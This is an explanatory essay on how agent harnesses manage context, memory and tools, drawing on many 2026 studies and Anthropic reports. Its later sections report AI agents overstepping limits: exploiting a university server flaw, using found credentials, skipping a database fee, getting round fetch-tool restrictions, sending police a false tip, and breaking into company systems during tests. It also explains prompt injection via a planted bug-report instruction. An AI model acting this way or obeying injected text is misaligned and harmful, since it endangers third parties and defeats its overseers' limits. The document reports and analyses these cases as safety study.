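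In March 2026, Anthropic described a newer harness and explained which parts of the earlier one had become unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown "context anxiety", wrapping up its work early when its context seemed nearly full. Compaction didn't fix this, so the earlier harness cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a handoff file. Opus 4.5 largely lacked the problem, so the new harness ran it in one continuous session with ordinary compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into one-feature stages, and the agent still worked coherently for more than two hours. Anthropic kept a planning agent that expanded the user's request into a written specification, because without one the builder produced a less complete application.

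These accounts are based on engineering experience rather than controlled experiments, but they suggest that rules for when to clear the context go out of date quickly. File memory may also be getting more useful. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that access to persistent files improved the model's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. A stronger model may write better notes or use them better. However, the company that sells both models ran the test, it covered only one game, and the reported ratio does not show how large either improvement was.

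Notes about failures may be the most valuable. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) had Claude spend several days writing software that predicts properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Its progress file recorded which approaches had failed and why, such as an equation solver that didn't work for the system. Without such entries, later sessions repeat the same failed approaches, because the repository usually contains no record of them.

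An agent's notes can also be false from the start. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two personal assistants and found that 86% to 100% of the stored proposals that the user had never accepted appeared as confirmed information. If an agent suggests a new calendar library and the developer doesn't reply, its memory may later list the switch as a decision.

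### Looking things up when needed

An agent doesn't need every file in its context if it knows where the files are. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start and uses search tools to find other material while it works. According to the Chinese developer site CSDN, OpenAI similarly advises giving its Codex agent a map of the documentation instead of a huge manual.

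Retrieval keeps the context short, and reading a file directly returns its current version. But retrieval takes extra turns, and the agent has to realise that there is something to look up. This makes it a poor way to deliver prohibitions, since an agent about to add a dependency has no particular reason to search for a rule against it.

Agents don't always use the facts they retrieve. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text contained the correct value in 55 test episodes, but agents acted on it in only 30 of them.

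### Stored facts that are no longer true

Many systems also store facts from earlier sessions, such as which database a service uses or which branch it deploys from. *LEDGER* (2026) gives both as examples of what a coding agent should remember. Either can change, leaving the stored copy out of date.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm outdated records do in *TEPA*. Agents repeatedly chose a tool for a given kind of task, and then the correct tool changed without notice. After the change, an agent with no memory succeeded 31% of the time, while one that kept every record of what had worked succeeded 21% of the time. An agent that replaced a record after each new success also succeeded 21% of the time, because the old record kept leading it to the wrong tool and it had few new successes to learn from. Zhou and colleagues' own system, which retires a record once it has worked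 in no more than about a third of its recent uses, succeeded 95% of the time.

A fixed program made the choices in this test, not a language model, so the 21% mainly reflects what happens when an agent trusts its memory almost blindly. The reasoning behind it is more general. Let ξ be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated record, η the chance that it then follows that record, and b the improvement in success that it gets from records that are still correct. Memory is worse than no memory when

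ξη > b

If an outdated record turns up in half of all tasks and the agent follows it 80% of the time, the loss is 40 percentage points. The memory is worthwhile only if the correct records add more than that.

Outdated memory can hurt real models too. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), GPT-4o had to reach a goal on a map with deadly squares. It succeeded 14.4% of the time when it trusted an outdated memory of the map and 28.8% when it discarded the memory. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an easier test, in which the current fact was always visible and the prompt explained which statements were newer. Replacing an unrelated fact with the old version of the current one cut Qwen2.5's correct answers from 74 out of 74 to 33. The newer Qwen3 got 65 right, so better models seem to resist outdated facts more, but not completely.

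Correcting the fact is not always enough, because the agent may have already drawn conclusions from it. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) found that accuracy was 90.7% when a fact had changed but an old conclusion based on it stayed in memory, and 99.6% after the researchers removed the conclusion. Most memory systems can't trace such connections on their own. In *MEME*, a benchmark of six systems, the average score was 2.9% on questions where a change to one fact altered another.

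When someone states the new fact outright, replacing the old one works well. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a real language model. Keeping only the latest value for each subject gave 89% correct answers, the same as their own system, while keeping everything gave 58%. Ranking the newest fact first is a weaker fix, since the old one may still be in the context. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two methods that always ranked the same fact first, and their accuracy still differed by at least 29.5 points when the model couldn't see dates.

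Replacement is a bad way to store a history of events, though. *AMBER* (2026) studied web agents that rewrote their whole memory at every step. Only 25.6% of these memories still contained an error message after two steps, and 0.8% after five. The agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that only added to their memory. Frequent rewriting can also mix up the information it keeps. *Useful memories become faulty* reports that GPT-5.4 merged lessons from unrelated problems when forced to reorganise its memory at every step.

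This is why the file for the date module has separate rules for separate parts. The agent overwrites the progress lines, which describe the present state, and only adds to the notes, which record what happened. The note about `parse_offset` is in the wrong place, because it describes the present state of another module and the agent should be able to replace it.

### Sub-agents that return only a result

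To find out whether anything still uses `parse_offset`, the main agent could give the question to a sub-agent with a fresh context instead of reading forty files into its own. The sub-agent reads the files and returns a few lines, and the rest of its context is discarded. Anthropic's guide to context engineering describes sub-agents that use tens of thousands of tokens or more and often return 1,000 to 2,000.

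Delegating to a sub-agent keeps distractors and failed searches away from the main agent, but information can get lost in both directions. The sub-agent may not know the developer's rules unless the main agent or the harness passes them on. A sub-agent asked to "make the time-zone tests pass" could edit the tests without knowing that the developer had forbidden it. The main agent, in turn, can't tell what a short answer left out. If the sub-agent searched only for direct imports of a function and missed a script that loads it by name, its answer that nothing uses the function looks the same as a correct one. Asking for file paths and the exact search commands gives the main agent something to check.

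The lead agent also needs its own record. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, the lead agent in Anthropic's research system saves its plan to external storage before starting any sub-agents, because the harness truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens.

Anthropic reports that this system did substantially better than a single agent on complex research. Several agents also do more work than one, so the gain may not come from the separate contexts alone. Research divides easily into independent questions, and so does some software, such as a C compiler that Mishra-Sharma says Claude built over roughly 2,000 sessions. The cosmology software didn't divide as easily, because a small numerical error in one part shifted everything after it. Mishra-Sharma suggests that a single agent, starting sub-agents as needed, may suit such work better because the agent has to trace an error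 through the whole chain.

ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* warns that when agents share a memory, one agent's wrong note can mislead every other agent that reads it, and that an attacker could plant such a note. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that the company's hosted memory service logs which agent and session wrote each entry. Developers can restore an earlier version to undo a bad note, but only after someone notices it.

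## How the number of tools affects which one an agent picks

The agent that repaired the date function had only three tools, but many agents have dozens or hundreds. Builders often connect agents to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which each service provides a set of tools. More tools let an agent do more, but each one adds text to the context and is another tool the model could pick by mistake.

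### What tool descriptions cost

A tool description usually contains a name, an explanation in ordinary language and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types. A short one might look like this:

```
name:        send_message
description: Send a message to one person
arguments:   user_id (text, required)
             body    (text, required)
```

The harness normally puts every tool's description into the context before the user's request. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of an agent connected to five services with 58 tools in total, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens. GitHub's 35 tools account for 26,000 of these and Slack's 11 for 21,000.

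The number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens their descriptions take up. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fitted more than 300 tools into about 30,000 tokens, roughly 100 each. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), 120 of Alibaba Cloud's networking tools took 166,000 tokens in two Qwen models, almost 1,400 each. The same descriptions took about 56,000 tokens in a model that divides text more efficiently.

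The model also processes the descriptions again on every turn. ComplexMCP runs called the model 12 times on average, so 30,000 tokens of descriptions added up to about 360,000 tokens of input. If a provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has already processed, the descriptions cost 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1 times as much as processing them once.

### How the model chooses a tool and its arguments

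A model writes a tool call one token at a time, usually the name first and then the arguments. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model's internal state just before it writes the name. They gave the model two or three example requests for each tool, recorded its state at the end of each prompt, and averaged these states into one vector per tool. They could then predict which tool a new request needed by finding the closest vector.

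To test whether the vectors affect the choice, the researchers added the difference between two of them to the model's internal state. This made the model call the target tool instead of the requested one in 56% to 78% of tool pairs, depending on the model. Part of the choice therefore exists before the model starts writing the call. Some models then adapted their arguments to the new tool, and did much the same when the researchers supplied its name instead of changing the internal state.

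Models were more likely to call the wrong tool when a request was about equally close to two tools. In random pairs of one wrong and one correct call from BFCL, a standard benchmark for tool calling, the request behind the wrong call was more evenly balanced between two tools 74% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models tested were all much smaller than frontier models, which may choose between similar tools more reliably.

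An agent can make three kinds of error with its tools. Suppose the developer asks it to tell Maria that the date function works again. The agent could choose the wrong tool and message the whole team with `notification-send-channel` instead of messaging Maria with `notification-send-user`. It could choose the right tool but give it the wrong arguments, such as another Maria's user ID. Or it could make a call it didn't need, such as a web search to check whether 1900 was a leap year.

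Tool calls with invalid names or arguments have become rare. In ComplexMCP, the Claude and Gemini models made fewer than 0.1 such calls per task. But they made between 0.65 and 0.91 calls per task that had the correct format and still failed, for instance because the user ID didn't exist.

A schema doesn't fully explain how to use a tool. For example, it can require a due date as text without specifying whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". Anthropic suggests adding a few sample calls to the description, which raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90% in its internal tests.

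### How accuracy changes as tools are added

In July 2026, Li, Song and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-plus on ToolBench, a public benchmark where the model had to choose the right tool for a request. It chose correctly 92.4% of the time from 15 tools and 78.2% of the time from 640. They also found that larger tool sets made a model more likely to call no tool, with the share of such failures rising from 8% to 19%.

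Most agents do harder work than choosing one tool for one request. ComplexMCP, published in May 2026, has 47 tasks in simulated apps for messaging, shopping, booking flights and the like, and the hardest need more than 30 different tools. It tested four models while gradually adding irrelevant tools. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 mostly maintained their performance with the full set, while the older GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did much worse once there were more than 300 tools.

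Models can differ widely in how well they handle a large number of tools. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested four models on simple office tasks with 100 tools visible. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task, while Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of them.

Anthropic's current documentation page *Tool search tool* warns that Claude gets worse at choosing tools when it has more than 30 to 50 of them. The page cites no experiment, and its warning is hard to reconcile with the results for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. A fixed limit is probably not very useful, because the effect depends on the model and on which tools the builder adds.

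### Why extra tools cause errors

A longer list of tools gives the agent more options, takes up more tokens and usually includes more tools that resemble the right one. Any of these could make the agent choose the wrong tool more often, and most experiments change all three together.

The best evidence suggests that an agent is more likely to pick the wrong tool when other tools resemble the right one. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) combined 370 functions from BFCL into one collection, which included near-duplicates such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`. A keyword search picked five functions for each request, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one. When the correct function was among the five, the model chose it 87.1% of the time. When the search ranked the correct function second to fifth, meaning at least one wrong function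 matched the request better, this fell to 60.9%.

Five short descriptions take only about 1,000 tokens, so neither length nor a large number of tools can explain these errors. However, the lower figure comes from only 23 requests. Some of the errors may also be harmless, because the test counts only one function as correct even if a near-duplicate would do the same job.

*EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, also gives reason to doubt that the number of tools matters by itself. Agents with 170 tools scored 9.8 points lower than agents with six general ones, such as file search and Python, and used 19% more tokens. But scores did not fall steadily as tools were added. The researchers attribute the lower scores to tools that did the same analysis in different ways, with different assumptions about units or averages. Agents sometimes combined results from these tools as if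 the results were comparable.

Token load probably matters less for strong models, which lose little accuracy from length alone. It still makes agents slower and more expensive. With 120 tools, Qwen3-Max took more than 100 seconds to choose one and write its arguments.

A builder can use the design in *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) to test which problem affects a particular set of tools. The list has a fixed length and always contains the right tool. The rest of the list is either random tools or the tools most similar to the right one. If accuracy is much lower with the similar tools, merging or renaming some of them should help more than shortening their descriptions.

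### Retrieving a shortlist

Instead of listing every tool, a harness can search the collection with the user's request and show the model only the best matches. Alibaba Cloud's system works in four steps:

1. In advance, it builds two indexes of the tool names and descriptions, one for searching by meaning and one for exact words.
2. It searches both indexes with the request, which gives two ranked lists.
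3. It gives each tool a score based on its two ranks.
4. It shows the model the tools with the highest scores, usually 15.

The score in step 3 is

score = 1 / (c + rank by meaning) + 1 / (c + rank by words)

where c is a constant that keeps a single high rank from dominating. If c is 60, a tool ranked third by meaning and fifth by words scores 0.031. A tool that ranks first in one list and doesn't appear in the other scores 0.016.

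With 3,616 tools available, the system included the right one among the 15 it showed 98.2% of the time, compared with 83.1% for searching by meaning alone and 67.7% for searching by exact words alone. In a separate test based on real cloud requests, showing 15 tools instead of 372 cut the average time to choose from 55.7 to 6.2 seconds and the input from about 506,000 tokens to 21,000. Alibaba runs this system commercially, so it has an interest in how these comparisons turn out.

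A shortlist only helps if the model then chooses correctly from it:

chance of calling the right tool = chance that it is listed × chance that the model chooses it from the list

For example, if the search lists the right tool 97% of the time and the model then chooses it 93% of the time, the agent picks the right tool about 90% of the time overall (0.97 × 0.93). In Alibaba's test with 3,616 tools, the search listed the right tool 98.2% of the time, and the model chose the right one 81.6% of the time overall. The model therefore chose correctly in about 83% of the cases where the right tool was listed (81.6 / 98.2), so nearly all the errors happened after the search had found the right tool.

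Making the list longer raises the first probability but tends to lower the second. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues measured both on 120 requests:

| Tools shown to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Right tool listed | Chosen when listed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| About 2, varying by request | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

In the middle row, a small trained program set how many of the top-ranked tools to show the model for each request. This made the model's choices more accurate but left out the right tool more often. Overall, the method differed from always showing five tools by about two requests, too few to say which is better. The model also had to choose a tool even if none was suitable, whereas a real agent could search again.

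A shortlist of tools can look better than it is, because a long list from a small collection will often contain something relevant by chance (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *The 99% Success Paradox*). If 10 of 58 tools relate to a request, a random list of 20 includes at least one of them about 99% of the time. A builder should therefore measure how often the list contains every tool the task needs.

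The more tools a task needs, the more likely it is that at least one will be missing. If an agent needs five tools and the harness lists each one 97% of the time, all five will be available in about 86% of runs, assuming the omissions are independent.

### Searching for tools on demand

An agent can also search for tools during a run. In Anthropic's version, the context starts with a search tool and, ideally, the three to five tools the agent uses most. When Claude needs another tool, it sends a query such as "weather". The service searches the names, descriptions and arguments of up to 10,000 other tools and returns up to five matches by default. It then adds their full descriptions to the conversation, where they remain available on later turns. The earlier text stays the same, so the provider can still reuse its stored copy of that text.

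Anthropic estimates that searching for tools on demand reduces the context used before any work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700 in a setup with more than 50 tools. In its internal tests with large tool collections, on-demand search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The smaller gain for the newer model suggests that stronger models have less trouble with a full list of tools.

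ComplexMCP found the opposite effect. Agents did best when they could see every tool, even though this used far more tokens:

| Tools visible to the agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Shortlist of 60 | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Shortlist of 30 | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| Search on demand | 36.9% | 25.5% |

The likely reason is that ComplexMCP's tools depend on one another. Before sending a message, an agent may have to find the recipient's user ID, check whether the contact is blocked and obtain a permission. A search for "send a message" finds the sending tool but can easily miss the tools for the earlier steps, and an agent that has never seen them may not know to search for them. The search also used a small, general-purpose model, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

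*ToolSearcher* (2026) tested how well a small Qwen model could find the right tools in libraries of 4,000 and 8,000. Scores were lower with the larger library for all three search methods tested. With 8,000 tools, a single search gave an F1 of 0.42, searching over several turns gave 0.52, and training the model to search with reinforcement learning raised this to 0.64.

Agents don't always use the tools they find. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) reports that agents tended to choose tools from their latest search even when an older result would have been more useful. In about 45% of cases where a failing agent already had a suitable tool, it had found that tool more than two searches earlier.

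On-demand search therefore suits large collections of mostly independent tools. If the tools depend on one another, a builder can load them as a group or name each tool's prerequisites in its description. Anthropic also recommends listing the available tool categories in the system prompt so that the agent knows what it can search for.

### Showing only tools that fit the current state

A tool can be relevant to a task but useless at the current step. Babu and Iyer propose hiding such tools until the agent needs them. Their method records what information each tool requires and what it produces, then applies these steps before every model call:

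1. List what the agent knows and what it needs to achieve.
2. Find every tool whose required information is available, and work out what the agent would know after using it.
3. Repeat from each of these new states until one contains the goal.
4. Take the shortest sequence of tools that reaches the goal, and show the model only the first.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 p.m. The request gives the date, the description and the new time, but `update_event` also requires an event ID. The only useful first tool is `search_events`, which returns that ID. Once the agent has the ID, the harness hides `search_events` and shows `update_event`. It never shows `delete_event`, because deleting is not part of the sequence.

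Babu and Iyer compared this with simpler filters on 102 tasks, averaging the results over four models:

| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| All tools usable in the current state | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Only the next tool in the sequence | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

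Simply showing fewer tools made the agents worse. Keyword matching can leave out the tool the agent needs. Showing every currently usable tool avoids that problem but includes many that are irrelevant to the task. It may also confuse the model by hiding `update_event`, the tool that gives the agent a reason to search for the event.

The 99% reflects the filter's performance more than the models', because the filter determines the correct sequence and gives the model a single tool, leaving it only the arguments to fill in. The test was also synthetic, with accurate records for every tool and no unexpected failures. In real use, one wrong record could hide a tool the agent needs.

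The method suits routine office work, where a builder can define the goal and the steps in advance. It would be hard to use for repairing the date function, because nobody knows beforehand which files the agent will need to read or what it will learn from them. Strong models also gain less from it. Claude Sonnet 4 already completed every task with all 100 tools visible, so the filter mainly saved tokens.

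### Calling tools from code

The model can write a short program that calls several tools, processes their results and returns only the final answer, instead of making one call at a time and reading each result.

Anthropic gives the example of finding which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, the agent requests each person's expenses separately, and more than 2,000 expense items enter the context. A program can fetch the same records, total them, compare the totals with the budgets and return only the two or three names. Anthropic reports that this approach lowered average token use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose by about three points on one internal test and five on another benchmark.

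Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested the method more carefully, with three open models on 119 simulated office tasks. Rai fixed the main comparisons before running the final test. The agents had 42 tools, and in the code version they searched for the ones they needed before writing a program:

| Model | Ordinary calls, all tools | Code | Code, without descriptions of results | Tokens, ordinary calls | Tokens, code |
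|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Having the models write code cut token use by 70% to 90%. The improvement in success is clear for Qwen and Nemotron, but Gemma's is small enough to be due to chance. Two of the models did much worse when the tool descriptions didn't explain the format of the results. The model has to write the code that processes a result before it has seen one, so the program may fail if the model expects a list of invoices and gets a single record containing that list.

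The main comparison mixes the effect of code with that of searching for tools. Rai also compared code with ordinary tool calls when both used a shortlist picked by a separate small model. Code still did better, raising the success rate from 82.4% to 98.3% for Qwen, from 86.6% to 93.3% for Gemma and from 56.3% to 67.2% for Nemotron. But the tasks came from only 21 templates. After allowing for that, the advantage on Rai's combined measure of success, tokens and speed was statistically reliable only for Qwen.

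When agents could already call tools from code, adding the shortlist did not reliably improve results. A builder with such an agent should probably improve the descriptions of what the tools return before adding another model to choose tools. Calling tools from code is less suitable when the agent needs to read each result before deciding what to do next, such as when it investigates an unfamiliar bug.

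### Calls the agent didn't need

Even an agent with only one tool can use it too often. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, April 2026) tested 16 models on school mathematics problems. Each model first answered every problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as simple for a model if it answered correctly at least four times, and complex otherwise. Each model was then allowed to decide whether to use tools.

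On average, models made 0.93 tool calls per simple problem. Access to tools lowered accuracy on these problems but usually raised it on complex ones:

| Group of models | Simple problems, without and with tools | Complex problems, without and with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial and other leading models | 93.2% → 86.4% | 16.4% → 46.0% |
| Models trained to reason with tools | 93.2% → 89.9% | 18.3% → 29.1% |
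| General open models | 95.8% → 81.3% | 14.1% → 15.6% |

Models hardly adjusted their use of tools to the difficulty of the problem. The leading models made 0.53 calls per simple problem and 0.58 per complex one. In a separate test where none of the available tools was relevant, top models called none in 80.2% of cases, and open models in 62.5%.

The evidence that models make needless calls is stronger than the evidence that these calls cause harm. GPT-5.2 made only 0.10 calls per simple problem, yet its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.0%. For the calls alone to explain this drop, about four in ten of them would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Some of the loss may come from the different prompt. The researchers also sorted the problems by the same scores they later used as the baseline, so a problem that a model answered correctly by luck was more likely to count as simple.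 Its score would tend to fall on a second attempt even without tools.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two causes of unnecessary tool calls. First, models poorly estimate what their own knowledge covers. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even on problems it almost always solved without tools. Second, training often rewards only a correct final answer, so it does not penalize unnecessary calls. During one such training run, the number of turns with tool calls rose by 65%.

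Training can reduce both causes. Teaching a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer correct answers with fewer tool calls reduced its tool use by 82.8% and slightly improved its accuracy. Changing the reward to account for efficiency reduced calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, without lowering accuracy. Builders who can't train the model can still remove tools the task doesn't need.

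Agents can also make too few calls. The most common failure in ComplexMCP was skipping a check of the current state. In one case, an agent added an item to a shopping cart and paid without looking at what was already there, so it also bought a banana left over from an earlier session. Looking up a fact the model already knows wastes a little time, but the model can learn what is in a user's cart only by checking.

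## How tool permissions and tool failures affect the outcome

A tool lets an agent look up something it would otherwise have to guess. Albayaydh and colleagues describe research in which models facing a vague request tended to invent a missing argument instead of asking the user for it. An agent asked to message Maria doesn't have to invent her user ID if it can search a staff directory. But the tool that sends the message can also send the wrong message to the wrong person, and a later lookup can't undo that.

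### When a tool fails

Tools fail for ordinary reasons, such as a dropped connection or an expired login. If each call fails at random with probability q, and the agent tries each call up to r more times, a task that needs n calls gets through with probability

(1 − q^(r+1))^n

If a task requires ten tool calls and each call has a 20% chance of failing, an agent that never retries finishes the task 11% of the time. Allowing one retry per call raises this to 66%, and allowing two raises it to 92%. A harness can retry failed calls itself, without a model call.

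Models don't always retry a failed tool call. ComplexMCP, the benchmark of simulated apps, makes some calls fail on purpose, with a fixed random seed so that anyone can repeat a run. In one task, the user asked the agent to like a contact's latest post. GPT-5.1 found the contact and the post, but the call to like it returned a network error and a request to try again. It told the user about the network issue and stopped. The correct solution was to call a tool that speeds up the app's connection and then like the post.

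Li and colleagues call this habit strategic defeatism and found it especially prominent in GPT-5. GPT-5.1 completed 19% of the tasks and made only 2.6 successful calls per task, compared with 10.1 for human volunteers. Its report was truthful, so the user knew that the post had not yet been liked.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents coped well when a fifth of their tool calls failed, which seems to contradict this. The kind of fault may explain the difference. An agent can get past a random failure by trying again, but in ComplexMCP it may have to work out that a second tool can repair the first.

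An empty result is more ambiguous than an error message, which at least shows the agent that something is wrong. In another ComplexMCP task, Gemini 3 Flash searched the local news for "toy industry" and got an empty list. It shortened the query to "toy" and found the article, but it could easily have told the user that there was no such news. A tool that returns last month's price or another customer's record gives the agent even less reason to look again. Tools can make such errors easier to notice by returning the date of each record and the exact query they ran.

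Retrying can also repeat an action that has already succeeded. If a payment service issues a refund but the connection drops before it replies, the agent sees a failure, tries again and pays the customer twice. The usual protection is to give each request a unique identifier and reuse it when retrying, so that the service ignores the repeat. Without an identifier, the agent should check whether the refund went through before trying again.

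### Changes the agent should not have made

ComplexMCP also measures the damage agents do. After each run, a program compares the state of the apps with the state they should be in. It counts the required changes (T), the required changes the agent made correctly (M), and the items the agent altered that should have stayed the same (M_b). The completion rate is M/T and the misbehaving rate is M_b/T. A task counts as completed only if the completion rate is 100% and the misbehaving rate is zero.

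| | Tasks completed | Required changes made | Wrong changes, relative to required ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 19.1% | 24.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 85.8% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.8% | 75.5% | 7.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.6% | 72.1% | 10.9% |
| Human volunteers | 93.6% | 97.7% | 0.8% |

GPT-5.1 looks like the safest model mainly because it did so little. It made roughly one wrong change for every 17 right ones, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash with one in 20. Claude Opus 4 made one for every 10, and the volunteers made one for every 120. None of these models is current, so the gap between people and the best agents has probably narrowed since. The set of 47 tasks is also small.

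One of Gemini's runs shows how an agent can make a wrong change. The user asked for several things, including a flight to Warsaw, where a friend would be waiting. The agent made 69 of the 74 required changes, but it booked the flight for Carl Lee, the only saved passenger it found, instead of the user. It then paid for everything in the booking list without opening the list, which already held an unpaid ticket for Lee on another flight. In its final message, the agent reported a successful booking without naming the passenger.

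Newer models seem to be more careful with destructive actions, such as deleting files. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports rates of destructive actions of 18% to 25% for that model in Claude Code and 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluators supplied the start of the model's output, which probably makes bad behaviour more likely than in ordinary work.

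The same summary reports that Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. An agent can produce many outputs in one run, so the share of runs affected could be higher. If each run has 100 outputs, a rate of 0.01% could affect up to one run in a hundred.

### Outside text that the model obeys

Suppose the agent repairing the date function opens a bug report on a public website. Below the bug's description, a stranger has written that any coding agent reading the page should also post the project's passwords in a comment. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The harness appends the page to the context as text, like everything else there, and nothing in how the model works guarantees that it will treat the developer's words as instructions and the stranger's as information.

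The attack's success rate depends heavily on the setting, according to figures VentureBeat took from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the agent operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length first, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

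If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30 tries. But in a fifth of the cases, no attempt had succeeded after 200 tries, which suggests that some attacks hardly ever worked on this model while others worked quickly. The average success rate for single attempts is therefore a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success.

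Later models are much harder to attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

The title of that article overstates the result. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and attackers outside a test can adapt to the model. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A 2% attack success rate is tolerable if the agent can only summarise web pages, but not if it can also read the company's email and transfer money.

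### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Agents can also overstep without any attacker. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes what Claude models did on real websites during tests and the company's own work. The fullest outside account is Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). These are the main cases:

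| Model | What it was working with | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Random web pages, on which it had to invent and perform example tasks | Sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A university's scientific tool, which it could not reach | Exploited a software flaw and ran commands on the university's server |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A local government's property map | Used credentials it had found to query the server behind the map |
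| Claude Mythos 5 | A state agency's public dashboard, for a statistics project | Queried the agency's database without paying the fee |

In a further group of cases, Claude got around limits that Anthropic had built into its fetch tool, which opens web pages.

The police tip shows how a list of prohibitions can leave a gap. Anthropic had forbidden Haiku to sign in or register anywhere, buy things, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but it had not banned filling in forms. The model came to a page with a tip form and wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty. The police received the tip, though Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

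The tip was dated July 18, and Anthropic didn't discover it until September 28. No detective followed it up because the police department's system had flagged it as spam, but the department still called the delay unacceptable. Reading the records afterwards can reveal such an action but can't undo it.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. Mythos Preview treated restrictions as faults to fix, whereas GPT-5.1 made the opposite mistake with the network error by treating a temporary fault as permanent. Training a model to recover from failures may therefore also make it more likely to evade restrictions, unless it learns to tell the two apart. Builders can make this easier with error messages that distinguish "the service is down, try again" from "you do not have permission, stop and ask".

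After finding these cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Of the evaluations that used public websites, it moved some offline and stopped running others. It is also moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. Its new tooling blocked every case in the report in testing, but that is weak evidence that it will block cases nobody has seen yet. The company acknowledged that alignment training alone is not currently sufficient.

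Anthropic says Claude's unintended actions had minimal real-world impact. Some involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) links the disclosure to a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The test instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

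Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It then searched roughly 481 million and found no others as severe. Such incidents therefore look very rare, but most of the agents in those transcripts probably had no internet access to misuse.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test that indicates what a capable agent may do with open access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The rate for office work should be far lower, because the task was to break into something and the usual safeguards were off.

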